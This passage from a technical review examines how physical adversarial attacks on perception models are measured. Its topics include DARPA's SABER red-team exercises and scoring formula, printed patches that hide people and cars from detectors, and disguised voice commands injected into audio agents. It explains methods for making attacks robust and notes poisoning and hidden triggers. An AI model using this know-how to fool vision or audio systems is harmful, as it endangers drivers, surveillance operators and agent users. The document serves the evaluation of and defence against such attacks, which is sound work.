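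Weighting made a similar difference in some of the paper's experiments. For a classifier of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the average failure rate over cells from 10.7 to 3.7 percent. On a simple problem with two-dimensional points, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.49 percent, because the model's mistakes lay near the boundary between two classes, where inputs were most common. For a classifier of small color photographs, the weighted and unweighted rates were nearly equal.

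Zhao and colleagues also give upper confidence bounds, which call for some caution. For the two-dimensional problem, they report a bound of 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate. But their formula gives about 0.9 percent with the variance they list, so at least one of the published numbers seems to be wrong or mislabeled.

The method is also hard to apply to realistic inputs. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small picture has thousands of dimensions. For the digits, the researchers compressed each picture to eight numbers and tested only the 170,000 cells that inputs were most likely to fall in. A cautious tester could count every untested cell as a failure.

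The profile may be wrong too. Developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category, so the training data is a poor guide to how often each category occurs in use. And if a cell contains no labeled examples, the method treats the model's most common answer there as correct, which would hide a region where the model is consistently wrong.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System*, extend the approach to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They consider a failure probability more useful in practice than an average of worst cases, because hardly any model can withstand every permitted change to every input and every practical application accepts some risk.

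### Attackers do not draw inputs at random

Dong's argument is convincing for accidents, but attackers seek out the worst case. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) excludes malicious attackers in a footnote because their behavior is hard to model as a distribution over inputs.

The same paper describes older research on conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. Zhao and colleagues conclude that testers should not spend their whole budget on such bugs. This advice is sensible for accidents but not for attacks. In the road-sign example, an attacker who could choose every input would always choose night, raising the failure rate from 5.3 to 60 percent.

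But attackers rarely have that much control. Someone who puts a patch on a road sign chooses the pattern, the sign and the position, but not the weather or the speed, route and camera of each passing car. Likewise, someone who plants instructions in an email chooses the text but not what the recipient will ask an AI assistant to do with it.

The operational profile is therefore still useful for the conditions that the attacker doesn't control. Let $a$ stand for an attack, $c$ for a condition, $w_c$ for the probability of that condition in use, and $s(a,c)$ for the chance that the attack succeeds in it. An attacker who must settle on one attack can achieve at most

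$$\max_a \sum_c w_c\, s(a,c).$$

The sum weights the conditions by how often they occur, and the maximum represents the attacker's choice. The attacker may also influence the weights, for instance by choosing a sign on a road with heavy night traffic. The choice of road is then part of $a$, and each road has its own weights.

### One attack for every condition

A laboratory test on image files often measures something else. The tester computes a new attack for each picture, so the result averages the best attack for each condition. That average can be higher than what a single deployed attack achieves, but never lower:

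$$\max_a \sum_c w_c\, s(a,c) \;\le\; \sum_c w_c \max_a s(a,c).$$

This holds because no single attack does better in any condition than the best attack for that condition, and summing the success rates with the same weights preserves the order. The two sides are equal only if one attack is the best in every condition that occurs.

Suppose a camera is equally likely to see a sign from the left, the front or the right, and an attacker has three patches:

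| | From the left | From the front | From the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Patch 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Patch 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Best patch for each view | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who is allowed to pick a different patch for each picture reports an attack success rate of 100 percent, but an attacker who has to pick one patch for a real sign succeeds a third of the time.

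A fourth patch might work half the time from every direction. With an average success rate of 50 percent, it would be the best one to deploy, even though another patch does better from each single view. A tester who prints the strongest digital attack and finds that it works poorly on a real object may therefore be underestimating the danger. A fair test would use an attack designed to work across many conditions. The set of conditions in which a fixed attack succeeds is its operational envelope, and an attacker will want one that covers the common views.

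The gap also disappears if the attacker can control the view. At a spot where every car approaches from the front, the second patch succeeds every time.

Some published tests already measure a fixed attack. The researchers who altered a right-turn sign photographed it from 15 positions, so their 73.33 percent success rate is an average over those positions for one attack. That average weights each position equally, but a car's camera may see a sign from some positions much more often than from others.

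DARPA argues more broadly that earlier research gives a "large upper bound" on how well attacks work, and that nobody knows whether they reach that bound in practice. Its reasons are the differences already described in access, conditions and control of the input.

As noted earlier, a measured success rate is a *lower* bound on what the best attacker with the same access could do, because the tester's attacks may be weak. The rate can also overestimate what the same attack would do in the field, because the tester may have unrealistic access. A single published rate can contain both errors, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

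*SABER*, DARPA's web page for the resulting program, states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. That claim is too strong if it includes civilian systems and cruder methods, because people have worn masks to fool ID.me's identity checks. There is much less public evidence of attacks on military systems.

### DARPA's field exercises

SABER is a 24-month program to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military vehicles under realistic conditions. Contractors develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit, a government team plans and runs the exercises, and existing military research projects supply the vehicles. Two exercises of nine months each include four week-long experiments. The first experiment sets a baseline with existing tools, and the later experiments add the contractors' new ones.

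In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle crosses terrain to reach a destination, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, small helicopter-like drones carry out reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to reduce the share of missions that succeed. Both exercises measure the performance of the whole system, so a patch that fools the camera but doesn't slow the vehicle, perhaps because a laser scanner still detects the road, wouldn't change the speed score.

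The red team starts without passwords, model parameters or pre-installed backdoors. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to black-box and "hidden-box", by giving the team different amounts of information. The comparison could show how much access helps an attacker against a working vehicle. Zhang's team measured this effect only for a small classifier.

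SABER's results cover less than operational robustness as defined here, because its rules require every attack to work through the AI. The red team may break into the vehicle's computers and change the model's parameters to affect how the vehicle steers, but it may not take over the steering directly. This restriction isolates the weaknesses that AI adds to a vehicle, but a real enemy would have no reason to follow it, so a vehicle could do well in SABER and still be easy to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that techniques that don't target the AI are often cheaper, more practical and more effective for hiding objects.

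### How SABER scores an attack

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides by the program's manager, gives the formula for the red team's effectiveness:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}.$$

$B$ is the system's performance without an attack, and $N$ is its performance under attack, so a lower $P$ means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and reflect what matters in each exercise. A higher $R$ means a more effective red team.

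Suppose a vehicle averages 10 meters per second normally and 6 under attack, so $P = 0.6$. Let $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.4$, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.4} = \frac{1}{0.525} \approx 1.90.$$

DARPA wants $R$ to rise 10, 20 and finally 40 percent above the baseline during each exercise. In this example, the red team could reach the last target without slowing the vehicle any further, by cutting $T$ to 0.2 and $C$ to 0.1. The denominator would then fall to 0.375 and $R$ would rise to 2.67, a gain of 40 percent. Even an attack that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect ($P = 1$, $T = C = 0$) would score 2.0, higher than the 1.90 for the attack that cut the vehicle's speed by 40 percent.

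DARPA says it designed the metric to show trade-offs, not to identify a single best attack. To see those trade-offs, readers need $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately. The weights may also differ between the two exercises, and DARPA will use each exercise's baseline results to decide how to scale time and cost. So an $R$ of 2.5 for the ground vehicle and 2.0 for the drones would not show that the ground vehicle is easier to attack.

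$1/R$ is the denominator of the formula, and it gets smaller as attacks become more damaging, faster and cheaper. If anything, it measures security, although the slides also call it a proxy for operational security risk.

The drone exercise has a different problem, which is that its definitions of $N$ conflict. The slides list "mission success rate" as $B$ and "mission failure rate" as $N$, but they also define $N$ as the system's performance under attack, which a failure rate does not measure. Suppose the drones complete 90 percent of missions normally and 30 percent under attack. $P$ is then 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, if $N$ is the success rate under attack, but 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, if $N$ is the failure rate.

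Using the failure rate would also reverse the scale. An attack with no effect would leave 10 percent of missions failing and get a $P$ of 0.11, which would look like severe damage. An attack that stopped every mission would get 1.11, although $P$ is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The call for proposals gives the workable definition, the ratio of performance with an attack to performance without one, so $N$ should be the drones' mission success rate under attack.

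Even with the right definition, $N$ and $B$ must be measured under the same conditions. Bastian's slides describe tests of the ground vehicle in increasingly difficult environments. If the testers measured $B$ on a flat track and $N$ on a steep hill, the formula would count the effect of the hill as an effect of the red team.

No results from the exercises appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but SAM Daily's contract notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems dated February 1, 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the program's 24 months began in February, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the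 second ends in November 2027. Detailed results may never appear, because the program involves secret material and DARPA must approve any publication.

### How actual use can help the attacker

DARPA's upper bound is plausible for a given attack on a given model, but it doesn't cover everything an attacker can do to a system. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model". The SABER slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI, including the surroundings, the sensors, the link that carries sensor data, the database of training examples and the model itself.

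Testing the finished model cannot reveal some of these routes. DARPA describes an attacker who breaks into the data store that developers use to retrain a vehicle's model. By altering the data, the attacker could make the model perform badly in one environment while it still does well on test ranges. Strong network security does not fully prevent such attacks. The National Academies warn that an adversary can use camouflage and deception to corrupt the data that sensors collect, and can plant a hidden trigger to set off during a mission.

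Extra routes raise the attacker's chances even if each one is unlikely to work. If three independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries all three succeeds with probability $1-0.8^3$, or about 49 percent. A laboratory test of only one route would show 20 percent.

Attackers in the field may also have more time to learn. An attack on image files might run for an afternoon, while SABER's red team can study each experiment and return with better attacks over nine months, although it gets no ongoing feedback from the vehicles' developers.

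Repeated attempts can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on what the attacker needs. A patch with a much lower success rate per attempt can therefore be more likely to achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a patch on a road sign fools only 5 percent of passing cars, and the attacker wants to cause one accident. The chance of fooling at least one of 50 cars is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92 percent. Now suppose another attacker wants to hide a vehicle from a drone with a patch that works 95 percent of the time, and a single detection gives the vehicle away. The chance of staying hidden through 50 looks is $0.95^{50}$, or 8 percent.

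Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. They often are not, because cars that pass in the same hour share light and weather, so successes and failures come in runs. This lowers the first attacker's chance of fooling at least one car and raises the second attacker's chance of staying hidden throughout.

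## Why do attacks that work on image files often fail on real objects?

An attacker who adds a pattern to an image file sets the exact value of every pixel the model receives. The attacker loses that control when printing the pattern and sticking it on an object, because the printer, the surroundings and the camera all change the pattern before it reaches the model. Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: designing the pattern on a computer, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model with the result. A test on image files skips the second and third steps.

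In one of the earliest experiments, in 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that the attack still worked, but less well than on the image files. Another team confirmed the loss when it varied the angle and distance, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), a patch on ordinary printer paper stopped a detector from finding objects in front of a webcam, but it had less effect on objects farther away.

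### From the file to the model

**Printed colors.** A printer cannot reproduce every color that a file can specify. Attackers therefore often design patches with a penalty called the non-printability score. For each pixel color $p_i$ in the patch $P$, the score takes the distance to the nearest color $c$ in a list $C$ of printable colors, and adds up these distances:

$$\text{NPS}(P) = \sum_i \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_i - c \rVert.$$

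The score is accurate only if the list of printable colors is accurate. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) notes that earlier studies used a fixed reference list, although the printable colors depend on the printer and the material and can be measured. For *TRAP* (2026), researchers printed a board of reference colors, photographed it, and trained a small network to predict how each color in a file would look in a photograph. They report that a patch designed only on files generally loses its effect once printed, because the printer, camera and lighting together distort it.

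Software can paste a patch in exactly the right spot, but a person taping one to a real object will be slightly off. Some patches also have to stay close to their target. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), researchers digitally moved a patch away from the object it was meant to hide, and it stopped working at about 400 pixels.

**Distance.** A patch of width $W$ at distance $d$, seen straight on, covers about

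$$\frac{F\,W}{d}$$

pixels across, where $F$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With $F = 1{,}000$, a patch 24 centimeters wide covers 240 pixels at 1 meter and 24 pixels at 10 meters. The number of pixels in the whole square falls from 57,600 to 576. Details smaller than one pixel then blend together, so fine red and green stripes, for example, turn into a single brownish color. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain that this mixing removes fine patterns that the attack may depend on. It can happen again when software shrinks the photograph to the size the model requires.

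*DOEPatch* (2023) tested several patches in photographs taken at 2 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10 meters. The patches became less effective in the middle range, and all of them failed at 8 to 10 meters. Effectiveness declined more gradually in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). The detector's average precision, an accuracy score that counts both missed objects and false detections, rose from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 meters.

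**Viewing angle.** A flat patch looks narrower from the side. At an angle of $\theta$ from straight on, its apparent width is about $\cos\theta$ times its full width, or 71 percent at 45 degrees and 26 percent at 75 degrees. The best patch in *DOEPatch* succeeded 70 percent of the time when it faced the camera directly, and all the patches did worse at other angles. The patch in *Breaking the Illusion* worked at tilts of up to about 40 degrees around two axes but only 20 degrees around the third.

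Bright light can push part of an image to the highest value the camera records, which makes different bright colors identical. The patch in *Breaking the Illusion* stopped working when this happened. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, attacks weakened and defenses improved as the light increased across five levels.

Movement during an exposure blurs the pattern. Du and colleagues put patches on the roofs of cars and filmed them from above. The detector's score for a gray car fell to 25 percent of its normal level when the car was parked in the sun, but only to 34 percent when it was moving. For a white car, the figure was about 29 percent in both cases. The footage of moving cars mixed sun and shade, so the difference for the gray car may not be due to motion.

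**Lens and camera processing.** The lens blurs the image slightly, and the camera's software then turns the sensor readings into a picture. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticizes earlier physical attacks for assuming that these steps leave the pattern intact. The paper includes the processing in the design of its attacks, which can then target one type of camera by exploiting small differences between cameras. A patch that fails with one camera may therefore work with another.

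### Designing a patch for many conditions

Attackers can compensate for many of these losses by designing the patch on simulated conditions. The usual method, expectation over transformation, repeatedly draws random combinations of rotation, size, brightness and blur, applies them to pictures containing the patch, and adjusts the patch to do well on average. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\max_P\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L\big(f(t(x,P)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

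where $t(x,P)$ is a simulated picture of scene $x$ with patch $P$ under conditions $t$, and $L$ is the model's error as before. The result is one patch for many conditions, which is what someone attacking a real object needs.

*AdvScene* (May 2026) compared patches designed with different amounts of simulated variation. Patches designed without any variation had almost no effect away from the one view used to design them. A little variation helped slightly and a lot helped substantially, but adding more brought no consistent gain. Most of the improvement came from simulated changes in geometry, such as rotation, perspective and size. Patches designed only with blur and noise, or only with reduced camera resolution, almost never succeeded.

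These simulations improve an attack, but a good score on them does not replace a physical test. The patch is optimized on the same kinds of simulated changes that are used to score it, so errors in the simulation affect both the patch and its score. If the simulated printer is too accurate or the simulated patch never curls at the edges, the score will be too high. The conditions the attacker chose to simulate may also differ from those around a real camera.

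### AdvScene's comparison with real photographs

*AdvScene* measures where a patch works after an attacker has attached it to an object. Let $\theta$ describe one viewing condition, including the camera's position, direction and zoom, and let $S(\theta)$ be 1 if the attack succeeds in that condition and 0 if it fails. In symbols, the patch's operational envelope is the set

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\},$$

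where $\Theta$ contains all the conditions under consideration. Photographing a real object in every condition would take too long, so the researchers rebuild the scene on a computer:

1. They photograph the scene from many positions without a patch.
2. From these photographs, software builds a three-dimensional model out of many small, colored, partly transparent blobs. It can render the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.
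3. The researchers design a patch using a single view of the object.
4. They add the patch to the model, with constraints that keep it on the object's surface and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.
5. They render the scene from new positions and run the AI system on the resulting images.

They tested this method on seven real scenes, each with one object. Three were traffic signs and four were office items, such as a laptop and a binder. They printed each patch, attached it to the real object and took photographs, averaging about 305 per scene. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph of the patch and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same position. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

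For comparison, they also tested flat overlays, a common shortcut in which software adjusts the patch's shape for the viewing angle and pastes it onto a picture of the scene. These are the attack success rates:

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
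| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The overall success rate for flat overlays is only 6.5 percentage points too high because the errors in individual rows partly cancel. The overlays overestimate success in two rows and underestimate it in the other six, with an average error of 19 points per row, ignoring direction. Within one meter and beyond 45 degrees, flat overlays succeeded in 59.85 percent of cases, while the real patch almost never worked. The overlay showed the patch as if it faced the camera, which is not how a patch on a real surface looks from the side.

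The errors stop canceling if the camera's usual position changes. Suppose a camera always faces the object nearly straight on, half the time from 1 to 3 meters and half the time from farther away. The real patch would succeed 42.7 percent of the time and the flat overlay 29.2 percent. The overlay would underestimate the real patch's success rate by 13.5 percentage points, although it overestimated the overall rate in the original test.

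The rebuilt scenes have the same problem to a lesser degree. *AdvScene* reports 99.30 percent consistency with the real photographs, meaning that the two overall success rates differ by 0.70 points. But beyond three meters, the rebuilt scenes overestimate success by about 15 to 17 points. The researchers suggest that small errors in the model or the estimated camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels.

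The paper also doesn't report how many photographs each row contains. This makes it hard to interpret the 66.89 percent rate for steep angles at 1 to 3 meters, which is higher than the rate for looking straight on. It doesn't explain this result, but the objects photographed from those positions may have happened to be easier targets.

The researchers then rendered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They rendered each scene 2,457 times, varying nine aspects of the view, such as distance, height and zoom. Patches worked best from views close to the one used to design them. In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way weakened the attack more than moving it the other, because cars pass a roadside sign on one side. Larger patches were generally stronger but still failed at unfavorable distances and angles. A patch designed for an object in one scene rarely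 worked on the same kind of object in another.

The driving results have weaker support than the results for everyday objects. A car's camera usually records a sign from more than three meters away, where the rebuilt scenes were least accurate. The check against real photographs also used a classifier and attacks aimed at a chosen label, while the driving tests used detectors and attacks that keep the sign from being detected. Rendering also leaves out the printing step. Penalizing unprintable colors made little difference to a patch's envelope in the renderings, which suggests that the penalty does little to weaken an attack, but renderings can't show how much it helps once a patch is printed.

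### Patches for hiding cars from the air

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around it. Their field measurements come from Du and colleagues (2021), but their results on image files are new.

The study uses different measures for files and for the field. Both are based on the objectness score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the detector's confidence that a part of the picture contains an object. On files, software can add a patch to a picture without changing anything else. If a car's score is $s$ without the patch and $\hat{s}$ with it, the relative fall is

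$$\frac{s-\hat{s}}{s},$$

and the study averages this over all cars. A higher value means a stronger attack. In the field, no two recordings are identical, so the researchers divided the average score with the patch by the average score without it:

$$\text{score ratio} = \frac{\text{average score in frames with the patch}}{\text{average score in frames without it}}.$$

A lower score ratio means a stronger attack. The ratio can't be converted exactly into an average relative fall. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.45 and another's from 0.6 to 0. The average relative fall is 75 percent, but the ratio of the average scores is 0.225/0.75, or 0.30, which corresponds to a fall of 70 percent.

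Neither measure is an attack success rate. If a score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the detector's threshold is 0.5, the ratio is 0.67, but the detector still finds the car.

On image files, the patches around the car lowered the score by 85.5 percent and the roof patch by 72.6 percent. In the field, the roof patch worked better. On the same street in the sun, it gave score ratios of 0.251 for a parked gray car and 0.285 for a parked white one, compared with 0.429 and 0.748 for the patches around the car. Woo and Lee suggest that patches on the ground depend on precise alignment with the car, while a roof patch moves with it and stays visible.

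The reversal rests on two cars at one site. It also depends on the measure, because Woo and Lee report average precision on files too. These are their results for patches designed with and without simulated snow, rain, fog and other changes to the whole picture:

| Patch | Simulated weather in design | Fall in score (higher is stronger) | Average precision (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | No | 72.6% | 6.0% |
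| Roof | Yes | 53.8% | 4.1% |
| Around the car | No | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Around the car | Yes | 79.4% | 4.9% |

The roof patch was slightly stronger on image files when measured by average precision, so a tester using that measure would have picked the placement that also worked best in the field.

The measures also give conflicting results about weather. Patches designed with simulated weather were weaker when measured by the fall in score, even when the test pictures contained simulated weather, but stronger when measured by average precision. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather doesn't necessarily help, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. Du and colleagues field-tested only patches designed without simulated weather, so there are no field results to settle the question.

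The field data also can't separate the effect of a car's color from that of the light. In a second location, a car park filmed from 60 meters, the roof patch gave ratios of 0.509 and 0.746 for the gray and white cars in the sun and 0.208 for a blue car, which was filmed only in the shade. Du and colleagues explain that practical constraints, such as getting flight approval, kept them from testing every combination.

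The field tests also compared the patched cars with cars that had no patch, not with cars that had a random pattern. In the new tests on image files, random patterns on the roof lowered the score by 29 percent, so part of the effect in the field may come from covering the roof.

### How to set up a controlled test

Bagley and colleagues designed a test that avoids many of these gaps. To compare patches meant to hide a person from a detector, they stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed the patches on a flat screen in front of each one. This let them switch patches without moving anything else, which would not be possible with real people, who move, or with attached patches, which never sit in quite the same place twice.

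They filmed each cut-out from 2 to 9 meters away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. They recorded the detector's highest score for a person in each frame, then averaged these scores for each patch. They repeated the test with a black screen to see how well the detector finds a person when part of the body is merely covered, and with random noise to see whether any busy pattern would have the same effect as the patch.

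These controls mattered because the detector became less confident at greater distances even without an attack. Without a control, a tester could mistake that drop for the effect of the patch. The attack's effect also generally shrank with distance, but with large spikes that the researchers could not fully explain. They expected the patches to work best from straight ahead and steadily less well toward the sides, but the results followed this pattern only roughly. Testing from only two or three hand-picked positions could therefore be very misleading.

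The new patches use larger areas of uniform color to survive the blending of pixels, and they beat an older patch at most distances and angles. On image files, they also transferred well to some detectors other than the one used to design them, but in physical tests their results against other detectors were too weak to report.

This control makes the setup somewhat less realistic. A screen emits light and skips the printing step, and cardboard doesn't bend or move as a person does. When the researchers tested the patches with real people, most changes in position and rotation caused the attack to fail. A laboratory test like this is good for comparing patches, but measuring the success rate in actual use still requires printed patches on real targets.

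*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a simpler test with a printed patch. A pedestrian stood still with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest while a camera approached from 20 meters. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank, but failed completely when the patch was printed on it. The researchers used the same vehicle, camera and pedestrian both times, but acknowledge that weather, light and exact position may have differed between the two recordings.

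### Printed patches that still work

Some recent attacks still work when printed. Yan and colleagues printed patches 24 centimeters wide and had volunteers wear them in offices, corridors and cluttered settings. They report that the detector missed the wearers and that success rates stayed high at several distances and angles. But the longest distance they measured was 1.5 meters, which they call far range. Many surveillance cameras are farther away, and the patches in *DOEPatch* failed at 8 to 10 meters.

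Another April 2026 study, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the success rates as high but report none for the physical tests. Their photographs, in which detectors miss the targets, show that the attack can work but not how often.

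A defender therefore can't assume that printing will stop an attack, or that a defense that works on files will work equally well in front of a camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested several defenses on 540 frames of printed patches taken with a phone. Most defenses that did well on files also did well on these frames. PAD, which looks for patches and removes them, was an exception. Many other defenses beat it on the phone frames because it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

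### Reporting the result as a grid

A single success rate cannot describe results that vary this much, so testers should report a grid of distance, angle and light, with the number of trials in each cell. In this invented example, the testers tried to hide a person from a detector. They ran 20 trials per cell with the patch and 20 with a random pattern of the same size. Each cell gives the number of misses with the patch, followed by the number with the random pattern:

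| Distance | Bright, facing | Bright, 30° | Dim, facing | Dim, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 18 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 15 / 1 |
| 5 m | 9 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 11 / 2 | 6 / 3 |
| 10 m | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 8 |

Overall, the detector missed the person in 113 of 240 trials with the patch, or 47 percent. For an operator whose camera is always 10 meters away, the relevant miss rate is 17 of 80, or 21 percent. The random pattern did just as well at that distance, so the attack gain, the number of failures the patch adds, is about zero. Operators with other cameras can weight the results for each condition by how often it occurs in their own system.

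The number of trials in each cell limits how precisely the attack's success rate can be estimated. If an attack fails in all 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even this small grid takes 480 trials, counting the random pattern. As with the road-sign videos discussed earlier, frames from one recording are not independent trials, so each new trial should involve setting up the scene again, including reattaching the patch.

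The report should also name the printer, material, camera and detection threshold, since changing any of them could change every cell. It should leave untested cells empty. In the seven real scenes of *AdvScene*, attack success at steep angles was 0.19 percent within one meter and 66.89 percent at 1 to 3 meters, so estimating either cell from the other would have given an error of about 67 percentage points.

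## What does noise do to the measured success rate?

Results can vary from one trial to the next even if a tester keeps the patch, camera and position the same. Noise here means any variation that the attacker did not choose. For images, it includes sensor errors, compression and weather. For sound, it includes room echo, background voices and distortion from loudspeakers and microphones.

Noise affects the attack success rate in three ways. It can destroy a fragile attack, which lowers the rate and makes a weak defense look strong. It can also cause benign failures, which happen without an attack but raise the raw success rate because they are counted as successful attacks. Finally, it makes each outcome partly random, so the same attack may succeed in one trial and fail in the next.

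### Fragile attacks

*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) compares two attacks on models that classify sounds. One adds a faint perturbation to an existing recording. The other generates a new recording, such as a slightly different gunshot, that the model assigns to a class the attacker chooses. On clean files from one dataset, the two attacks had similar success rates against a widely used model, at 90 percent for the perturbation and 86 percent for the generated sounds.

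The researchers then degraded the recordings. After they reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz, which removes the higher frequencies, the generated sounds still succeeded about 74 percent of the time. The faint perturbations lost more of their effect. MP3 compression, filtering and added noise gave a similar pattern. The strongest added noise was 20 decibels below the level of the sound, while the perturbation was about 32 decibels below it, so the noise had roughly 14 times the power of the perturbation.

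A developer who compressed all incoming audio and tested only the faint perturbation would overestimate the protection compression gives. The test needs to include an attack designed to survive the noise.

### Failures that the attack did not cause

Attack gain corrects for benign failures by subtraction:

$$\text{attack gain} = \text{failure rate under attack} - \text{benign failure rate}.$$

The tester must measure the miss rates with and without the patch under the same conditions. Suppose a detector misses a person in 30 percent of rainy views without a patch and in 55 percent with one. The raw success rate is 55 percent, but the attack gain is 25 percentage points. Without the patch, the detector finds the person in 70 percent of the views, so the patch causes it to miss 25/70 of those, or about 36 percent.

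That last figure assumes that the patch never corrects an error. If it does, it must break more of the good views to produce the same total. Out of 100 views, the possibilities include:

| Errors the patch corrects | Good views it breaks | Share of the 70 good views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 36% |
| 10 | 35 | 50% |
| 30 | 55 | 79% |

To find out which row is right, the tester has to compare the same view with and without the patch. Software can do this easily on image files, but a physical test usually gives only the two overall rates, so 36 percent is a lower bound.

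Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, applied the paired method to image files. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had detected the person in the same picture when a plain gray square replaced the patch. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) uses a similar rule, with the unaltered version of the patch as the control. Liang and colleagues warn that subtraction can understate an attack when the control causes many failures. If heavier rain raised the benign failure rate to 90 percent, even a patch that caused failures in every remaining view would have a gain of only 10 points.

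Results from Torp and colleagues show how much the measures can differ. The model Audio Flamingo 2 misclassified 92 percent of the attack sounds they generated from one dataset. It also misclassified 82 percent of sounds from the same generator without the attack, so the attack raised the error rate by 10 percentage points. Among sounds whose harmless version the model got right, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time. Dividing the 10-point increase by the 18 percent that the model got right without the attack gives a lower figure, 56 percent, which suggests that the attack also corrected some errors.

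An operator who wants to know how often the system will fail needs the raw failure rate. The paired rate is better for judging the attack's strength, but it covers only the cases that the model can handle. In street pictures, Liang and colleagues measured paired rates of 35 percent for the model InternVL3-2B and 39 percent for the detector YOLO26s. InternVL3-2B's slightly lower rate could mislead an operator, because the model found the person in only 305 of the 999 pictures with the gray square. YOLO26s found the person in about three quarters of the pictures when they had no patch.

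The choice of control matters too. Bagley and colleagues tested their patches on image files against DETR, a detector they had not used to design the patches. A random pattern cut DETR's average precision from 100 to 78 percent, and one of the adversarial patches cut it to 51 percent. Nearly half of the loss from the adversarial patch could therefore come from covering the person with any busy pattern. Against the detector used to design the patch, the random pattern accounted for less than a tenth of the loss.

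Benign failures can also lower a success rate if the attack relies on the model understanding its input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed disguised voice commands into users' speech and tested 11 audio agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27 percent, but it completed only 42 percent of ordinary spoken requests without an attack. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 69 percent, and completed 93 percent of ordinary requests. Poor comprehension is probably not the whole explanation, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash also handled ordinary requests well but had an attack success rate of 45 percent. Subtracting a baseline would not fix this, because an agent rarely carries out a malicious command that nobody gave, so the tester has to report performance on ordinary requests next to the attack success rate.

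### A baseline for every condition

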